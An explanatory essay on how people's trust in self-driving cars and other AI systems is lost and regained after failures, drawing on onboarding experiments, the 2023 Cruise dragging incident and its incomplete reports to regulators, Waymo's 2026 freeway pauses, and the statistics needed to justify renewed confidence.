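Pairs of similar examples with different outcomes could show people where a rule stops applying. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this in nine lessons about an AI that answered questions on short texts. After each question, people saw two more examples from the edge of the topic, one where they should use the AI and one where they should answer alone. They then wrote a rule in their own words.

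Of the 50 people who saw the contrasting pairs, 25 wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 of the 50 who learned from examples chosen by another method, without the pairs. Those in the first group who wrote accurate rules later scored 63 out of 100 for their answers, compared with 54 for the rest of that group. But the group as a whole did about as well as people who had no lessons and could see the AI's answers instead (both scored 58).

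Even this result can't be credited to the pairs alone, because people who saw them also saw a list of typical words for each topic. The AI was also unusually easy to learn about, since it was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, yet half the participants still missed the pattern. A car that fails to brake for one pedestrian in ten when the sun is low is much harder to learn about by watching.

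For the owner, a pair of clips would show the same crossing at noon and at dusk. Five such pairs make ten clips with five failures, the same set that lowered her trust from 0.90 to 0.70. The manufacturer should therefore give the failure rate in each kind of light with the pair.

### Replaying an old failure on repaired software

After an update, the manufacturer could run the new software on a recording or simulation of the crossing where the car failed to detect someone. The owner would see the old version drive on and the new one brake. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, announcing an update was enough to raise trust considerably. A replay would also show the owner what has changed, giving her a reason to stop judging the car by its earlier failure.

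One successful replay is still weak evidence, because engineers may have adjusted the software until it handled that particular crossing, and it could fail at the next one. Repairs can also cause new problems. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which people who build machine-learning systems described fixing one fault and seeing others appear elsewhere.

The manufacturer should therefore also test the update on crossings its engineers didn't use while developing it, in ordinary light and in low sun. The owner could then see the old miss beside the new result, with the failure rates before and after the update. If the new software still misses some pedestrians, at least one clip should show that. She could trust the car too much in low sun if she sees only successes, or too little if she sees only failures.

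### Before first use, after a failure or after a fix

Researchers have mostly tested failure information before first use, in the onboarding experiments and in the driving studies of advance disclosure. But a new owner has little experience to weigh against a misleading selection. The ten clips that take a new owner from 0.90 to 0.70 would take an experienced owner, with α = 90 and β = 10, only to 0.86. A new owner may also forget the information, as cruise control users forgot limits they had not encountered.

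No known experiment has compared showing people failure examples just after a failure with showing them later. In the study by He and colleagues, people did the exercise partway through their work with the AI, but not after an error that anyone had pointed out to them. There are good arguments for both timings. Just after the failure, the owner wants to know what went wrong that evening, and a noon clip of the same crossing could help her see that the problem was the light. But she has just seen a real miss, and seeing more failures may alarm her more than it informs her.

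The manufacturer could first ask a driver how many of 100 pedestrians she thinks the car would brake for in each kind of light. If she still answers 99 for low sun, showing her another failure is worth the risk. If she answers 60 for both kinds of light, the actual rates and some ordinary successes would help her more than another failure. Right after a failure, it seems sensible to tell everyone the condition in which it happened and how often the car brakes correctly in that condition, and to show them one success in the same condition. Further failure clips can be kept for people who still overestimate the car.

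After a fix, the manufacturer should wait until tests confirm the repair and then show old misses only next to the new results. If it shows them earlier, it asks the owner to believe in an improvement it has not yet established.

The table lists what researchers have tested and what is still an inference. For each comparison, trust and attention need to be measured separately in ordinary light and in low sun.

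| Recommendation | Evidence so far | Comparison that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| State the failure rate for each condition | Tested at the moment of decision, with reviews and images | The same failure clips with and without the rates |
| Describe the condition as a rule | Tested together with examples and rates | The same clips and rates with and without the rule, followed by scenes near its boundary |
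| Pair each failure with a close success | Tested only together with other teaching aids | The same failures, each with a matching success or an unrelated one |
| Match the share of failures to the real rate within a condition | Inference | Ten low-sun clips with one miss or with five |
| Teach weaknesses before first use | Tested, with gains in some tasks and none in others | The same lesson before the first drive or after a month of use |
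| Hold back extra failure clips just after a failure | Inference | The same clips that evening, a week later or never |
| Replay old failures on repaired software | Inference | An announced update alone, with one replay, or with results from new crossings, for repairs that work and repairs that don't |

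## When is regained confidence in self-driving cars justified?

Suppose the owner in the low-sun example comes to trust her car as much as she did before the miss, although nothing about the car has changed. That is a success if regained trust is good in itself, but if it is good only when the car is reliable enough to justify it, she is worse off than she was the day after the miss, because she no longer watches the road at dusk.

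The question is harder for driverless taxis. A passenger has no brake pedal, so trusting the car less makes her safer only if she stays out of it. Companies and regulators decide where such cars may drive, and they have to judge whether a car that failed is now good enough to return to the road.

### Winning passengers back

The case for quickly restoring confidence starts with injury rates. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, calculates that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, someone who reads about a robotaxi crash and goes back to driving herself is taking a bigger risk, and anything that changes her mind, even an advertisement, does some good. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, a law review article, states the underlying principle that a sensible transport system minimises the cost of accidents however they occur. Yet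 the judges in its study rated identical injuries as more serious when an automated car had caused them.

The case against renewed confidence in self-driving cars is that reassurance works whether or not the car has improved. The picture-naming experiment by Pareek and colleagues showed that announcing an update can raise trust in an AI above its original level even when the AI is no more accurate than it was at the start. Also, one human driver may misjudge a situation that other drivers would handle correctly, but every car with the same software may misjudge it in the same way.

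The two sides disagree mainly about cars that are safer than human drivers on average but dangerous in some particular situation. Both of the real cases that follow were disputes about such cars.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A fraction of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. According to Cruise, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

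Nobody disputes that the Nissan started it. The trouble was over how Cruise described the dragging.

| Audience | On October 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Saw a video that ended at the impact | Cruise did not correct its account |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Saw the full video and discussed the dragging | |
| NHTSA, the federal regulator | Heard a summary without the dragging, and that part of the video failed to play. Cruise sent the full video that day, but its written report left the dragging out | A second report also left it out. A third, on November 2, included it |
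| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Says that Cruise did not disclose the dragging. Cruise tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably interfered | Received the full video between October 13 and 16 |

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before these meetings. Cruise planned to play the video and answer questions, but when the video failed, nobody described the missing part. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and a preoccupation with correcting early news reports that Cruise's car had caused the accident. It did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead regulators in the meetings. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, points out that the firm was still reviewing documents when it published its findings, and that Cruise finally included the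 dragging in a written report "at the urging of GM."

The written reports had more serious consequences. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted a criminal charge, a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions.

By then Cruise had lost its driverless business in California, because the DMV suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The main grounds given in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the vehicles were not safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise updated the software, recalled 950 vehicles and replaced much of its leadership. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money that expansion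 would take, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. GM did not mention lost trust, so we can't tell from this case how much the omission hurt Cruise in the end, though Koopman thinks it was arguably the main reason Cruise had to stop operating.

The omission also made Cruise's later claims harder to believe. Outsiders can't inspect a driverless car's software, so they depend on the company to tell them what went wrong and whether the repair works. After October 2023, even someone who thought Cruise's cars drove well had good reason to trust the company less on both.

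Cruise kept its fleet on the road after the crash. Its chief executive called the crash "extremely rare" and weighed it against the company's overall safety record. That may have been a fair summary of the record, but all the cars still had the fault.

### Waymo's return to the freeway

*Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, after several of its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and began to resume them at the end of July. In between, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen of these incidents.

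About fourteen weeks after the return, on November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV said earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from driving into work zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

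Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But if a company announces corrective measures for a fault and the fault returns within months, people who regained their confidence over the summer did so too early. This seems to be a clear real-world example of people being reassured before the system was competent enough to justify it, even though the company's overall crash figures were good throughout.

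The restriction was much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo kept carrying passengers on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. In Lee and See's terms, this is specific distrust. But if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, despite the incursions, the restriction puts some people who would have taken one at greater risk in an ordinary car.

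By November 18 the DMV had given no date for the cars' return, and wanted proof that they could reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By November 30, Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

### What the 82% figure leaves out

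Waymo's figure comes from its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes. This record over so many miles is the best reason to think that a passenger is safer in a Waymo car than in most others. But a crash rate is an estimate of how often people will get hurt if the cars keep driving as they have, in the same mix of places. The DMV instead wanted to know whether the cars could cope with a closed freeway.

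An average can obscure whether regained confidence is justified. The figures in this table are invented, and Waymo's actual freeway record may be much better than the one shown.

| | Share of miles | Injury crashes per 10 million miles, human drivers | Injury crashes per 10 million miles, driverless cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95% | 20 | 3 | 85% fewer |
| Freeways | 5% | 10 | 15 | 50% more |
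| All roads | 100% | 19.5 | 3.6 | 82% fewer |

A company with this record could truthfully advertise 82% fewer injury crashes even though its cars were more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. A passenger deciding whether to take a freeway trip needs the freeway figure in the second row.

Many failures injure no one, so an injury rate leaves them out. The cars that drove into the closure on Route 101, for example, hit nothing. A car that stops after hitting a pedestrian also counts the same in an injury rate as one that drags her down the street, since each is one injury crash. At the invented rate above, 270 million miles would include about 97 injury crashes, so another one, however appalling, would raise the rate by only about 1%.

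Deaths are a problem of a different sort, because there are too few to count. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and more than 40,000 people die on the roads, or about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 270 million miles, that comes to 3.4 deaths. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average would still have about a 15% chance of one death or none, so even a very low count would be only moderate evidence that it was safer. (The comparison is crude, since those 40,000 deaths include many on rural roads where robotaxis don't go.)

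The result also depends on which human drivers and which crashes an analyst includes. Averages for human drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a careful driver gains less from switching to a self-driving car than the average driver does. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, separates the rate of all crashes from the rate of crashes that were the robotaxi's fault. A robotaxi with no at-fault fatal crashes may still have been in fatal crashes. Similarly, a car that brakes sharply for shadows might never be at fault when other cars hit it from behind, but its passengers would still get hurt.

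Finally, the software changes, and Waymo's analysis ends in June 2026, before the cars went back to the freeways. Miles driven by an older version are evidence about a newer one only if the update preserved or improved the relevant behaviour. If an update makes the cars drive better in one situation but worse in another, the long record will still look reassuring for some time.

Even so, incidents are not a better guide than rates. One incident can prove that a car mishandles a situation, but it can't show how often that situation arises or whether people handle it better. Human drivers would also seem too dangerous to ride with if we judged them by a few videos of their worst moments.

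### Two imagined drivers

After a crash, people compare what happened with what might have happened. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a paper on political hostility, describes how people blame someone more if they think that person could easily have acted differently and that doing so would have made the harm much less likely. With a driverless car, people can imagine either a human driver in its place or a better machine.

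The Cruise crash shows how much depends on the choice. Koopman's account supports the following comparison.

| Moment | An alert human driver | A better machine |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian crosses the car's lane ahead | Slows down, as California law requires | Slows down |
| The Nissan hits her in the next lane | Might brake or swerve, as at least some would | Recognises the danger and brakes |
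| She enters the car's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact | Probably can't react in time | Brakes at once and avoids her |
| The car has stopped after hitting her | Doesn't drive on without finding out what happened | Waits for remote staff to check |

Judged by the standard of a human driver, the car's failure to brake in the last second is excusable, but the dragging is not. A better machine would have avoided both. Koopman criticises the engineering report on the crash for switching between the human and machine standards. The report excused the late braking because a person could not have reacted so quickly, although the car could have. But when the car sped up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, the report relied on the car's confident prediction that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

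Robotaxis should be compared with human drivers when deciding whether to replace those drivers, and with a better machine when deciding what engineers should repair. A car can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. But the second standard is hard to meet in court, because after nearly any crash an expert can describe software that would have prevented it. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) conclude in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that manufacturers are right to worry about what juries will do.

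Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers can also be unfair. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. People notice that the person in the car was not in control. They imagine that person driving and assume he would have avoided the crash, even though he did nothing to cause it. They conclude that the technology interfered with the driver, and they hold its maker more liable than they would hold either the driver or the maker of an ordinary car.

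When people decide how much to blame a self-driving car for a crash, they compare it with an imagined driver who is awake, sober and looking the right way, whereas comparisons of crash rates use people as they really drive. So heavy blame after one crash is poor evidence that the car is unsafe, and a later fall in blame is poor evidence that it has improved.

De Freitas and colleagues also found that people who did not trust automated cars were more likely to reason like this. An earlier failure could therefore make people more likely to blame the car for a crash it had no part in causing, and then to trust it even less. This is an inference, because the research did not follow anyone from one crash to the next.

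Other research has also found that automated cars start at a disadvantage. In two studies described in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes, however difficult the situation, though they blamed both less when it was difficult. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) traces such judgments to how capable people believe the cars to be. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) adds that people put more blame on companies that overstate what their AI can do.

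Cruise's managers had some reason, then, to fear that the public would blame their car for the Nissan driver's crime. Their mistake was to focus so narrowly on defending the car over the first impact, for which there was a decent excuse, that they left out the inexcusable dragging that followed. Citing a good average safety record may not have helped much either. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman asks how people would have reacted to the dragging itself if Cruise had handled the regulators properly. Many would surely have been horrified, because almost any human driver would have known not to do it.

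### Why public surveys can't settle it

An annual public survey about self-driving cars can show a slow trend in trust, but it is badly suited to tracking recovery from a particular incident.

The first difficulty is timing. A survey sent every January would miss both of Waymo's freeway pauses in 2026 and the return between them, and any change in trust from one January to the next could equally be due to Tesla, new cities getting robotaxis, or something unrelated. Low trust after an incident also proves little by itself, because trust may have been low beforehand. In *Cruise says its autonomous vehicles can save thousands of lives*, Barrett (2023) reported in April 2023, almost six months before the Cruise crash, that Americans did not trust driverless cars.

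Sample size is another limit. If each survey questions a new group of 1,000 people and about half say they would ride in a driverless car, chance can easily move the result by four points from one year to the next. A three-point dip after a crash, followed by a full recovery, would be indistinguishable from that variation. And because the group changes each time, nobody can tell whether the people who lost trust regained it or others became more willing to ride.

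The wording of a survey question also affects what it measures. "Would you trust a self-driving car?" covers a Level 2 car whose driver must watch the road, a robotaxi on a city street and a robotaxi on a closed freeway. Researchers could learn nothing about work zones from even a sharp rise in reported trust. To detect recovery after the November incidents, they would need to have asked the same passengers specifically about freeway trips before and after them, and to keep asking once those trips resume. Passengers' bookings might be a better measure, provided that fares and waiting times stay about the same.

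### Choices about the capability that failed

In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) makes a similar argument about cars that converse with their drivers. Such a car may suggest routes, explain hazards and ask the driver to take over, all in the same voice. If it bungles a manoeuvre and then talks about it sensibly, the driver may accept the car again before its driving has improved. Feng therefore proposes judging trust repair by both people's immediate reactions and their later choices about the capability that failed.

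For the owner, this means looking at what she does when the sun is low, not at whether she likes the car again or uses it at noon. Doing so avoids two weaknesses of general trust ratings, which combine all driving conditions and can recover while people still behave cautiously.

Feng reviews existing research and reports no experiment, so whether good conversation restores reliance on bad driving remains untested. Feng suggests testing this by varying the quality of the advice and of the driving separately. Feng also recommends following drivers over repeated use and recording which software version they had each time, because an update can change what the car can do without changing the driver's expectations or the information the car has stored about the driver.

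The proposal tests whether confidence has returned, but not whether it is justified. An owner who starts answering messages at dusk again is relying on the capability that failed, which shows that her confidence has returned. Whether it is justified depends on how well the car now performs, and if it still misses one pedestrian in ten, she has chosen badly.

### Cause, fix and performance

Three things together would justify renewed trust in a capability that has failed:

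1. Somebody has identified the cause, in enough detail to predict where else the failure could occur. "Glare" is a start. "The camera loses low-contrast shapes when the sun is less than 12 degrees up" (an invented finding) also covers wet roads and glass buildings.
2. The company has tested a fix for that cause, including in ordinary conditions, in case the repair has made something else worse.
3. The repaired system has performed well in the condition where it failed, often enough for the result to mean something.

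The third takes the most work. If a car passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n. To show that her updated car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100 in low sun, the owner would need about 300 low-sun crossings without a miss. She would have to make about 6,000 crossings in all to get that many. To show that a robotaxi enters fewer than one closed freeway section in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a robotaxi entering one.

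No passenger or owner can gather that much evidence, but a company with a fleet, a test track and a simulator can. The first two conditions make the task easier, because engineers who know the cause can concentrate on the hardest versions of the situation without waiting for them to occur on the road. For something as rare as a pedestrian trapped under a car, staged tests are the only realistic option. Because the company has an interest in the result, a regulator or another outsider should be able to check it, particularly if the company has withheld something before.

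Judged by these conditions, the two companies got to different points.

| | Cause | Fix | Performance in the failing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, dragging a pedestrian | Identified: the software took the collision for a side impact, and a map error contributed | Software update and recall in November 2023 | Never shown in driverless service in California, where Cruise lost its permits |
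| Waymo, closed freeway sections, when it returned in July 2026 | Problems with construction zones, described in the recall report | Corrective measures | Failed: three cars entered a closure on November 5 |

A passenger can reasonably take a Waymo car across a city while the last column looks like this, because the evidence about city streets is extensive and the failures were on freeways. The owner can immediately go back to relying on her car at noon. At dusk, she should keep watching the road until the manufacturer gives her a new miss rate for low sun, and perhaps afterwards, depending on the rate.
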